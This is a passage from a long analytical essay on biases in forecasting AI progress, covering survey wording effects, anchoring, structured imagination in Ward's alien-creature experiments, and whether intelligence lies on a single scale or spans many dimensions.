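The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was published in September 2026 but surveyed the researchers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the survey's authors still cannot explain why the gap is so large. The gap has fallen below sixty years for the first time, but it is still more than three times the 18 years between the survey and its forecast date for high-level machine intelligence.

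The two questions differ in more than one word. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some researchers may also have taken "tasks" to mean mental work and "occupations" to include physical work. Others may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." That misreading is easy to make, since even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation of labor as requiring both capability and economic deployment.

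Examples may also have influenced the answers. Before the question on full automation, researchers gave dates for four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher. Both got later dates than any of the 39 narrower tasks that AI Impacts used elsewhere in the survey. A researcher who has just predicted that surgery will be automated in 2080 can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. The example is then a good reason for a late date, and the people who answered about "every task" may have given dates that were too early because they forgot the hard cases.

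AI Impacts' existing data allow a partial test. Many researchers considered four of the 39 tasks before giving a date for high-level machine intelligence, and different researchers saw different tasks. If those who saw harder tasks gave later dates, the examples affected how people interpreted "every task". To find out whether the examples did more than remind people of relevant tasks, the next survey could show everyone the same examples in different orders.

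The choice of question affects the forecast date more than most news about AI does. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, but asking about occupations instead of tasks in the latest survey moves it 56 years further away. Adamczewski pooled the two questions from 2023 and got 2073, which is hard to interpret because it averages two groups who may have had different events in mind.

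### Three scenarios for 2030

In 2025 there was a dispute over whether a set of scenarios had anchored the forecasts of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another project of the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and skilled forecasters. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then say each scenario best matched reality. The average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one.

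Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey's slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. The survey offered no scenario in which AI more or less stagnates. Yarrow worried that people who saw the slow scenario at the bottom of the scale would treat it as the least progress possible.

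One of the LEAP report's authors, not speaking officially for the institute, replied that the wording "best matching" covers any world that falls short of the slow scenario. The author trusted a sophisticated panel to understand this. The question was not meant to measure extreme outcomes, which other questions in the survey allow for. Some panelists thought that the slow scenario had already come true, so not everyone shared Yarrow's reading of it as near-AGI.

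Another defender, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that most respondents did not seem to find the slow scenario too demanding as a floor, since it received only 28%. Yarrow answered that 95% for the slow scenario could equally have been taken as proof that the panel had seen past the framing. Yarrow is right that a result is not evidence against anchoring if the opposite result would also have been counted as evidence against it. For the same reason, the 28% does not prove that anchoring occurred.

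The institute could settle the matter by randomly assigning panelists either the original question or a version with a fourth scenario, in which AI in 2030 is much as it was in 2025. If panelists had understood "best matching" as intended, the new scenario would draw support mostly from the slow one. If support for the rapid scenario also fell substantially, the original options had probably raised their forecasts. A third version, with a scenario faster than the rapid one, would test whether the original options had lowered forecasts.

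The dispute also exposed an error in the report that had nothing to do with anchoring. The institute had presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, although panelists had predicted a share of votes. Suppose a panelist sees a 60% chance of an outcome that 90% of the panel would call rapid, and a 40% chance of one that only 5% would call rapid. On the form, that panelist could enter the expected vote for "rapid" (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56%), the most likely vote (90%), or their own probability of the first outcome (60%).

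The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now uses the corrected wording too. The average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that progress has most closely matched the rapid scenario. The author who replied to Yarrow said that LEAP was also running its own tests of framing. In the April and May 2026 survey, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel again gave timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

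### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

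| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, so one surprise does not prove that a forecast was bad. The four results were far from independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, all four would occur together about once in 32,000 times on the superforecasters' figures, and about once in 500 on the experts'. However closely the results are linked, their joint chance cannot exceed that of the least likely one, so the superforecasters gave this combination at most 2.3%, and the experts at most 8.6%.

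Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both cases, as they had for AI, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

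Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, and the algorithms predict those well.

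Accuracy on these short-range questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. It therefore gives little help in choosing between the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk and the experts' 6%.

### Older predictions about energy and AI

Forecasts of energy costs help separate errors of judgement from errors that anyone using the same data would have made. In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of what various energy technologies would cost in 2019, made in interviews and surveys, with forecasts the researchers produced using statistical models. The models used only data from before the date of each forecast. They did better overall than the experts, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology.

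A model that fits a line to past costs can't be anchored the way a person can. Since the models' forecasts were wrong in the same direction as the experts', much of the experts' error probably came from a real change in the world, such as new policies that enlarged the market for solar panels. Only the experts' additional error could plausibly come from anchoring, and even that may have other causes, such as experts not looking closely at the cost data.

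Predictions of human-level AI have a reputation for being too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were not noticeably different from other people's. All the predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 were wrong.

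Forecasters seem to favour predictions of about twenty years, which is soon enough to interest an audience but distant enough that the forecaster may have retired before the prediction can be checked. But repeatedly predicting the same wait can be rational. If a breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year, the median wait is always about 20 years, however long people have already waited. Such a breakthrough would fail to arrive for 50 years in a row about 18% of the time (one half to the power of 2.5), so 50 years of failure is only a modest reason to lower the estimated yearly chance.

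The AI Impacts surveys do not show the same constant wait. The combined forecast was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, a drop of 27 years in eight years. Armstrong and Sotala's sample also contains predictions that people chose to make public, and someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to publish than someone who expects it in two hundred.

### Anchoring and its rivals

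Forecasters who are anchored on the present should underestimate change. Forecasts of the benchmarks, the Olympiad and the cost of solar power did, but the hydrogen forecasts and Simon's twenty-year prediction overestimated it. Anchoring could also explain the overestimates if the hydrogen forecasters started from official targets and Simon from early successes in AI, as they may have. But anyone who picks the anchor after seeing the error can explain any error, so we can't conclude from these records that anchoring was the cause.

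A forecaster may also have a good reason to stay close to the present. Most things change little in two or three years, as the success of the no-change algorithm shows. The superforecasters may have mistakenly treated AI as a typical case, giving its present state a weight that suits most questions but was not warranted for this one.

Poor intuition about exponential growth is another possible explanation. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year and now stands at 1. It grew by 0.5 last year, so someone who adds 0.5 a year expects it to reach 3 in four years, but continued doubling would take it to 16. This error could explain underestimates of the computing power behind AI systems. It explains underestimates of test scores less directly, because scores cannot exceed 100% and their growth must slow as they approach that limit.

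Ambiguity probably explains much of the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. It explains the benchmark forecasts less well, since a score on MMLU means much the same to everyone.

The way questions resolve can make forecasters look biased even when they have made no error. Forecasters on the Olympiad question predicted the year in which AI would win gold, so the question resolved as soon as that happened. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open and nobody would count it as a success for the sceptics. Early results from open-ended questions therefore make forecasters look too pessimistic about progress. Armstrong and Sotala's sample has the opposite problem, because only the predictions with early dates had come due by 2012, and those are the optimistic ones. The benchmark questions had fixed dates, so this selection effect cannot explain the forecasters'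 misses on them.

An experiment could tell most of these explanations apart. The organizers would give a large group of AI researchers the same facts about current systems and the same question about a fixed date two or three years ahead. They would then vary several features of the form independently and at random:

- an arbitrary number, high or low, that researchers compare with their answer before they give it
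- past progress on an ordinary graph, or on a logarithmic one, where steady doubling appears as a straight line
- a bare definition, or one with examples of what would and would not count
- a note on how often similar measures have changed sharply in the past, or no such note

If anchoring matters, the arbitrary number will move the estimates. If poor intuition about growth makes the estimates too low, the logarithmic graph will raise them, and should raise them most for the fastest-growing quantities. If forecasts differ because the questions are ambiguous, examples of what counts will bring them closer together. A forecaster with a sensible no-change prior will respond to the note about past changes and ignore the arbitrary number. To control for selective resolution, the organizers would score every question on its date, including questions where nothing had happened.

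The features have to vary independently because more than one explanation could be right. A survey the size of AI Impacts' latest would be large enough. With 1,500 people in two equal groups, the usual statistical tests would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. The average anchoring effect in the laboratory is more than five times as large.

The experiment would measure anchoring on a number, but the present state of AI is a different kind of anchor. Experimenters can't randomly vary how capable chatbots are at the time researchers make their forecasts. The nearest substitute is to vary the order in which people consider existing systems.

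### Language models as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts too, and they could share the anchors of the people whose writing they learned from. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that models' average estimate was 10.2%, and that 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. On the same question, 90% of 1,321 AI researchers gave answers between 0% and 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers.

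Such close agreement is not strong evidence that 10% is right, because the models were trained on much the same text, and 10% is a round number that writers on AI risk often use. The models may be repeating a common figure or may have drawn the same conclusion from the same arguments. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the bottom of the price range to 13.2% for one at the top, so simple copying does not fully explain the figure. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher.

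None of this measures anchoring, because nobody varied the anchor. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun varied it in a December 2024 preprint, though their questions were not forecasts about AI. They found that numerical hints shifted language models' answers, and that telling a model to ignore the hint or to reason step by step was not enough to prevent this.

In another 2024 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues used real forecasting questions and an informative anchor. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let each model revise its own. The revisions improved accuracy by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging each model's first forecast with the human median improved it more. The models had therefore moved in a useful direction but by the wrong amount. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may weigh such evidence better.

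Researchers can test language models for anchoring more easily than people, because each new conversation starts with no memory of the last. They could ask the same model to forecast a date thousands of times, with a different arbitrary year in each prompt, and plot its answers against those years. The slope would show how much the arbitrary year influences the forecast. It would not reveal anchors the model acquired in training, because those are present in every conversation.

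### Better ways to ask

Combining forecasts reduces some errors but doesn't remove the bias from an anchor that the forecasters share. In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Suppose every forecaster has the same bias b, plus an individual error that varies independently with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is then b² + s²/n. If b and s are both 1, the expected squared error is 2 for a single forecast and 1.01 for the average of a hundred, and it stays above 1 however many forecasters are added.

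Paying forecasters has a similar weakness when the answer lies far in the future. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with paying people to predict what other forecasters will say. This encourages effort and honesty, but if the whole group starts from the same anchor, the people who stay closest to that anchor may predict the group best.

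The most useful remedy is to ask the same question in at least two formats, assign respondents to them at random, and publish the results for each. This does not make the forecasts more accurate, but it shows readers how much the answers depend on the format. AI Impacts already does this when it asks for dates in two ways, although most accounts of its surveys give only the pooled figure. The institute's extinction estimates need the same treatment, with percentages and odds for experts as well as the public.

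Other improvements follow from the particular disputes. People who write questions about capability should define success and ask about adoption separately. A set of scenarios should include one in which very little changes. To prepare for judging small probabilities, people could practise on common and rare events with known odds before they estimate the probability of extinction. Forecasters should write down their own answer before they see anyone else's, because a group's published median is a powerful anchor even when it is good evidence.

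An organizer could use the same approach to forecast how capable minds could be. On a well-defined task, half the panel could start from the most capable human and work up, and the other half could start from the physical limits on computation and work down. Everyone would see both sets of facts before giving a final answer, so any systematic gap between the groups would come from the starting point.

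## Why imagined minds resemble known ones

A forecaster considering what minds could exist first has to imagine some. When people invent a new member of a familiar category, they tend to give it the typical features of the members they already know. Psychologists call this structured imagination. Thomas Ward, a psychologist then at Texas A&M University, studied it in the 1990s by asking people to invent animals for other planets. Structured imagination could lead a forecaster to underestimate how varied possible minds are, but it has less bearing on how intelligent a forecaster thinks they could be.

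### How it differs from anchoring, availability and anthropomorphism

Numeric anchoring pulls an estimate towards a number, while structured imagination shapes what a person thinks of before they estimate anything. For example, someone who pictures every future AI as a single individual with one memory and one set of goals will probably make estimates only about minds of that sort.

Availability means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so a person who has just read about a plane crash may overestimate the risk of flying. Easily recalled examples also play a large part in structured imagination, where the result is an invented thing rather than a judgement of likelihood.

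Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to things that are not human. Airenti, Cruciani and Plebe (2019), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Anthropomorphism*, give the examples of children who talk to dolls and adults who speak of a fire as if it had intentions. It does not require inventing anything, since the dolls and the fire already exist. Structured imagination does involve invention, but what a person invents need not have human traits, as when someone imagines an alien with fins. The two overlap when someone invents an alien and gives it a human trait such as jealousy.

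Warning forecasters against anthropomorphism deals with only part of the problem. A forecaster who stops picturing AI as a person may instead picture it as an ant colony, which is also a known kind of mind.

### Animals for another planet

In experiments published in 1994, Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals that might live on a distant planet. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and bilateral symmetry (a left half that mirrors the right), even when Ward told people to use their wildest imagination and not to worry about whether others would find the animal believable. Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, compared three sets of conditions with 105 college students. Even students told to make their creatures wildly different from Earth animals kept the usual features.

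Ward found much the same in the work of science-fiction writers, who have more practice and time. In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) argues that nearly all imagined aliens copy life on Earth or human history. In 1835 the New York newspaper *The Sun* reported that furry people with bat wings lived on the Moon. H. G. Wells's Martians set out to conquer and colonise, as European empires had done.

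Fiction is weaker evidence than the drawings, because authors have other reasons to make aliens familiar. Readers want characters they can understand, and film studios have to cast human actors. Some authors have imagined much stranger aliens. The alien in Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* is an ocean that covers a planet. In *Roadside Picnic*, by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, aliens visit Earth, ignore everyone and leave behind litter that people cannot understand. Even there, the title compares the visitors to picnickers and the humans to ants among the crumbs, so the aliens' strangeness is based on a known relationship between two known species.

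### The path of least resistance

Ward explained these results with his path-of-least-resistance model. A person asked to invent an animal usually starts from a particular animal, such as a dog, rather than from the general idea of one. They choose whichever animal comes to mind most readily, transfer its features to the new creature, and change some of them to suit the task. This takes less effort than inventing a creature from scratch, because the existing animal already supplies most of what they need.

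In 2002 Ward and four colleagues tested the claim about which animals people start from. They asked 30 students to list the first 20 animals they could think of, which showed how readily each animal came to mind. Another 71 students imagined a planet very different from Earth and drew an animal that lived there. After handing in the drawings, they wrote down anything that might have influenced them.

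Of the 71 students, 45 (63%) named at least one specific Earth animal as a source. They named 32 different animals, and all but three (the goldfish, the pterodactyl and the slug) were also on the first group's lists. The animals the first group had listed most often and earliest tended to be the ones the second group used most. The correlation was 0.53, or 0.72 excluding humans.

Humans were an exception to the pattern. Only one of the 30 students listed "human" as an animal, but 12 of the 71 based their creature on humans, more than on any other species. The researchers suggest that people contrast animals with humans when listing Earth animals, but contrast life on Earth with life elsewhere when thinking about aliens, so humans become a possible model. They also consider the possibility that people organise their whole idea of animals around themselves. Under either explanation, a forecaster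 may start from the human case without intending to.

Of the properties the researchers measured, ease of recall best predicted which animals people used. Other students rated the animals on how typical, familiar, common, likeable, humanlike and important to people they were. None of these ratings predicted which animals people would use once the researchers controlled for ease of recall, but ease of recall was still predictive after they controlled for all six ratings.

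The model does not explain everything in the drawings. Students who named an Earth animal drew less original creatures than the others, averaging 3.2 against 4.3 on a scale where 7 meant completely unlike any animal on Earth. But the most basic features were about equally common in both groups. Overall, 99% of the drawings had at least one standard sense organ, 97% had a limb, wing or fin, and 91% were symmetrical. Copying a particular animal does not easily explain why these features were about as common among students who named no animal, unless many of them had copied one without noticing.

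Those students may have been reasoning from more general principles. An animal that moves to find food does better if it can sense what is in front of it, and eyes have evolved many times in unrelated animals on Earth. If they reasoned this way, some of the resemblance was sound inference, though we can't tell from the drawings alone how much.

The researchers also tried to make familiar models unsuitable. They asked 135 students to invent tools for an intelligent alien species, and told about half of them that the species had no limbs. These students relied on Earth tools about as often as the others did (72% against 64%, a difference that could be due to chance), and the hammer was the most popular source overall. But they changed how the alien would hold the tool. Only 23% of their tools had handles, compared with 73% in the other group, and 39% had a mouthpiece, compared with 1%.

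The students noticed the constraint and dealt with it competently, but they did so by altering a hammer. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI has no body and can be copied may start from a person, remove the body, and keep every human trait that the question didn't require them to change.

### Examples seen a few minutes earlier

A correlation between naming an animal and drawing an unoriginal creature might only mean that less creative people do both. To test whether examples cause the resemblance, an experimenter has to control who sees them. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) gave 94 students 20 minutes to design as many new creatures as they could for an uninhabited planet just like Earth. Half of the groups first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, all with four legs, antennae and a tail.

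Students who had seen the examples drew as many creatures as the others, about three each, but put more of the examples' features into them. The table gives the average share of a student's creatures that had each feature.

| Feature | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Antennae | 5% | 17% |
| Tail | 15% | 37% |
| Four legs | 14% | 19% |
| Average of the three | 11% | 24% |

The difference for four legs was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers had picked the features arbitrarily and the task was to invent something new, so the students had no good reason to copy the features. Students also copied shared features when they designed toys after seeing three examples that each involved a ball, electronics and vigorous exercise. In a second experiment, with 91 students, a gap of 23 minutes between the examples and the task did not significantly weaken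 the effect.

Smith and colleagues ran a third experiment, with four groups of 20, to check whether the students thought they were meant to imitate the examples. The average share of the examples' features was 16% without examples, 25% with them, and 44% when the instructions asked for similar ideas. Among students told that examples restrict creativity and that their own ideas should be as different as possible, the share was 33%. The gap between 25% and 33% could be chance, but a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 20, so the instruction to be different helped very little at best. Marsh (1996), in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, found conformity to examples in three further experiments.

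Trained people copy examples too, including their faults. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to design products such as a measuring cup for blind people. Those who had first seen an example design reproduced its unsuitable features, even when the instructions explicitly prohibited one of them. The example cup had no device to prevent overflow, and people who saw it tended to leave one out. A forecaster whose examples all lack some ability may also fail to consider a mind that has it.

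People can also pick up a theme from examples without copying their details. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, showed participants creatures whose shared features all suggested hostility. The participants' own creatures had hostile features that none of the examples had. This is closer than direct copying to the worry about AI forecasts, since someone who has watched several films about murderous robots could invent a machine that resembles them only in its malice.

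### Creatures described as intelligent

Ward and colleagues had students list attributes that distinguish humans from other animals and rate how central each was to being human. In one of these experiments, published in 2000, they told other students to draw extraterrestrials with some of these attributes. Students made the creatures more human in form when they were described as intelligent, emotionally complex or having opposable thumbs than when they had less central attributes or none were specified.

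Ease of recall does not fully explain this. Arms and opposable thumbs were equally likely to make students think of humans, but only the thumbs made the drawings more human. The students seem to have treated human attributes as linked, so that a central attribute brought in the others but a peripheral one did not.

The same thing could happen when people imagine minds. A forecaster who hears that an AI is intelligent may also assume that it has curiosity, pride and a wish to survive, because those traits accompany intelligence in humans. This extends the finding, because the researchers scored the shape of bodies, and body shape and motives can vary independently. An intelligent alien with a human face, for example, could have any motives at all.

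A student asked to draw an intelligent alien has some reason to start from the human body, because humans are the only technological species we know of. But it would be a mistake to rely on one example as heavily as on many.

### From a drawing to a forecast

A person can draw a creature with two eyes without claiming that creatures without eyes are unlikely. The strongest grounds for inferring such beliefs from drawings come from *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* (Jern and Kemp, 2013). In its model, what people know about a category is a probability distribution, and they invent a new member by sampling from it at random. Someone who has seen several Greek salads learns which ingredients tend to occur and makes a new salad by sampling from that pattern. To invent a new kind of salad, they learn what Greek and Caesar salads have in common, make up a kind that shares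 those properties, and then make an example of it.

If people invent aliens by sampling from their beliefs about what is likely, then when 91% of drawings are symmetrical, the average person gives symmetry a probability of about 91%. This conclusion fails if people choose what to draw by some other rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that an alien animal would have a familiar body plan, and divides the other 60% equally among a hundred strange ones, giving each 0.6%. A person who samples will draw a strange creature 60% of the time, but one who draws the most likely creature will draw the familiar one every time, even though they believe a real alien would probably be strange.

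Jern and Kemp tested the model by showing people members of unfamiliar categories and asking them to generate new members. They argue that sampling explained the results better than several alternatives. The model fits the drawings of alien animals less well. If people had sampled from their beliefs about how common each animal is, they should have used the animals rated as most common most often. But these ratings did not improve predictions once ease of recall was taken into account. The comparison is imperfect, because people need not believe that animals common on Earth are common elsewhere. Still, it suggests that people used whatever came to mind first. If so, their drawings are a poor guide to their beliefs.

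The task also influenced what students drew. They had a few minutes to draw one or a few creatures, and faced no penalty for implausible ones. They had to draw something another person could recognise as an animal, which encouraged them to include eyes and legs regardless of what they believed was possible.

People have sometimes believed what they imagined. Djorgovski recounts how the astronomer Percival Lowell mistook an optical illusion of faint lines on Mars for irrigation canals and published three books about them. Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had picked up radio signals from Mars, and Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. The frequencies the three men were studying cannot pass through the Earth's upper atmosphere. Each of them assumed that alien minds would use the technology of the day and would want to talk to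 humans. Djorgovski chose these stories to illustrate a thesis, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

Asking people for likelihoods directly would avoid the problem with drawings, and *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* (2023) comes closer to doing this. Four groups of participants read about an encounter between a human and an alien and judged how likely the alien was to have various mental states. The study was designed around the idea that people attribute feelings to a creature if it behaves the right way and its body is made of the right kind of material. But its questions are about one alien that has already been described, while a forecast of the range of minds concerns aliens that nobody has described.

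To link imagination to forecasting, researchers would have to ask the same people both to invent a mind and to estimate what share of possible minds would have certain traits, such as a fear of death or a single stream of attention. Evidence for the link would be that people who invented humanlike minds also gave high estimates for human traits. Showing unusual examples first to a randomly chosen group would test whether the examples change the estimates or only the inventions. Until someone does this, the drawings are good evidence that people find it hard to think of unfamiliar creatures, but only suggestive evidence that they consider unfamiliar minds improbable.

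### Working from principles instead of examples

Some instructions reduce people's reliance on known examples. Ward's group asked 203 students to invent fruit for another planet. Of those given no special instructions, 66% named a fruit or similar plant from Earth as a source. Asking students to be as creative as possible made little difference (62%), but telling them to use their wildest imagination and not to "feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth" lowered the figure to 48%. Both instructions raised the average originality score by about the same amount, from 2.6 to between 3.1 and 3.2 out of 7. Students asked only to be creative therefore invented more original fruit than those given no special instructions, but started from Earth fruit nearly as often.

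In 2004 Ward, Merryl Patterson and Cynthia Sifonis found that people told to work from abstract properties, rather than from particular animals, came up with more original creatures. For a mind, this would mean asking what it has to do before asking what it is like. It has to take in information, keep some of it and choose between actions. None of these requires it to have one body, to forget, or to care whether it is switched off, so a forecaster who includes those traits needs a reason for each.

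Having to give reasons may in itself make people more imaginative. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the usual experiments prompt people to think of familiar things by naming a familiar category. Its participants instead saw a group of abstract shapes and made another member of the group. Their answers were more imaginative when they were asked to explain their thinking before and during the task, but not when the group included a shape that did not fit with the rest.

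However, the raters in Ward's experiments judged originality by how unlike Earth animals a creature was, so a creature that could not live anywhere could still score 7. A forecaster who works from principles will consider more kinds of mind, but still has to work out which of them could exist and how likely each one is.

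## What the range of intelligence means

To say how wide the range of possible minds is, forecasters first need a way to compare minds. Many people picture a single scale, on which any two minds are either level or one is higher. The alternative is a space with one dimension for each ability. One mind can then be ahead of another in some abilities and behind in others, so most pairs of minds may have no overall ranking. The range on a single scale is the distance from bottom to top, but in a space with many dimensions it also includes how much minds differ in their mix of abilities.

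### Two agents and three abilities

Suppose two agents take tests of three abilities, each with a maximum score of 10.

| Ability | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering places | 9 | 5 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 5 |
| Conversation | 2 | 6 |

If all three abilities have equal weight, B wins by 16 points to 15. If memory counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, A wins by 6.6 to 5.2. If arithmetic and conversation have equal weights, A leads whenever memory counts for more than about 38% of the total. The weights can't be derived from the scores, because they depend on what the agents are for.

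The ranking also depends on the units. If the memory test had a maximum of 20, A would score 18 and B would score 10. With equal weights, A would then lead by 24 to 21, although neither agent's memory had changed. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, makes a similar objection to graphs of AI capability. A small rise in a test score can reflect a large rise in ability, or the reverse, and the intervals on a combined index depend on its builder's assumptions.

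Suppose B's memory score rises to 9 out of 10. B is then as good as A at remembering places and better at everything else, so B ranks higher with any positive weights and any units. Mathematicians call this dominance. It becomes rarer as the number of abilities grows. If abilities vary independently, the chance that one of two random agents is better at all n of them is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. Dominance is much more common if agents that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so how well a single scale works is partly an empirical question.

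### From Sloman to "strange intelligence"

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman set out the second picture in 1984, in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022), Sloman wanted a more systematic study of minds that drew on what researchers had learned about animals and computers. He wrote that the space has "many discontinuities" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022), and rejected both a smooth continuum and a single major boundary between things with minds and things without. Giving a memory to a thermostat that had none, for example, is a discontinuity because it adds a new kind of ability rather than more of an existing one.

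In later work, Sloman distinguished a space of designs from a space of niches, where a niche is a set of requirements that a design might have to meet. Evaluating a design for a niche usually produces a list of trade-offs rather than a yes or no. In the example above, the niche would determine the weights, so agent A would rate higher in a squirrel's niche and agent B in a shopkeeper's.

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. This does not prove that minds can be very different. Infinitely many copies of one chatbot, each with a different number memorised, would be different programs but alike in every way that matters.

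In 2008, Yudkowsky drew a map of the space of possible minds, which he called mind design space. All humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot is a region of minds that may be much smarter than humans but are still recognisably people, and around that is a region of minds that these might grow into. The rest of the map contains every other possible mind, including many AI designs. Yudkowsky compares having a word for "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

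Yudkowsky argues against generalizing about minds by counting possible designs. A trillion bits can specify any of 2 to the trillionth power designs, so a claim that every mind has some trait has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has it has that many chances to be true. But these chances are not independent, and most strings of a trillion bits don't describe a mind. The large number of designs also doesn't cast doubt on a well-supported claim, such as that no mind can send signals faster than light. The count is a better argument against claims based only on what humans are like, such as that every mind must fear death.

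In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses the idea of a space to argue against predictions of superhuman AI. Kelly compares the single scale of intelligence to the old belief in a ladder of nature. Bacteria and humans have both been evolving for three billion years, so neither is above the other. No one knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels can remember where they put several thousand acorns, and calculators beat everyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

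This conclusion goes too far. A mind better than humans at everything humans do would be smarter than humans however those tasks were weighted. Kelly expects no such mind to exist, because he thinks engineers always have to make trade-offs. He makes the same assumption in a list of possible minds on his blog, The Technium. But trade-offs are unavoidable only when a designer's resources are fixed. A modern phone is faster than a desktop computer from 1980, stores more and uses less power, because its makers had better technology. Trade-offs may prevent any mind from being the best at everything and still allow one that is better than humans at everything.

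In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible minds. In his account, natural selection shaped animals to survive in a dangerous world and, in many cases, to deal with allies and rivals, which gave them strong drives such as fear and a desire for status. Developers train language models to imitate human text, then to solve tasks that earn a reward, and increasingly to win users' approval. An animal that fails badly at one essential task may die, so it needs to be fairly good at many things, whereas a language model can fail at an easy task and remain in use. Karpathy therefore expects the models' abilities to be more uneven than those of animals.

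Karpathy's argument is more useful to a forecaster than a count of designs, because it predicts how particular minds will differ. Its weakness is that different pressures can have similar results. For example, a model that learns to win approval may develop some of the social skills that humans evolved. Karpathy also concedes that language models are not a pure example of non-animal intelligence, because they learned from things people made.

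Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most detailed argument against the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. Nobody has a definitive list of these kinds or a correct way to weight them. If one model gives an AI an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score. They also argue that "human-level" is a poor standard because it favours what humans happen to be good at, just as a dolphin-level standard would favour echolocation, which people do badly.

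Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which are far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. They call such a mixture "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of minds that work like ours. They say a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. If the correlations are strong, however, Model X and Model Y will usually rank minds in much the same order, and it matters less that both are arbitrary.

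### Correlations between abilities

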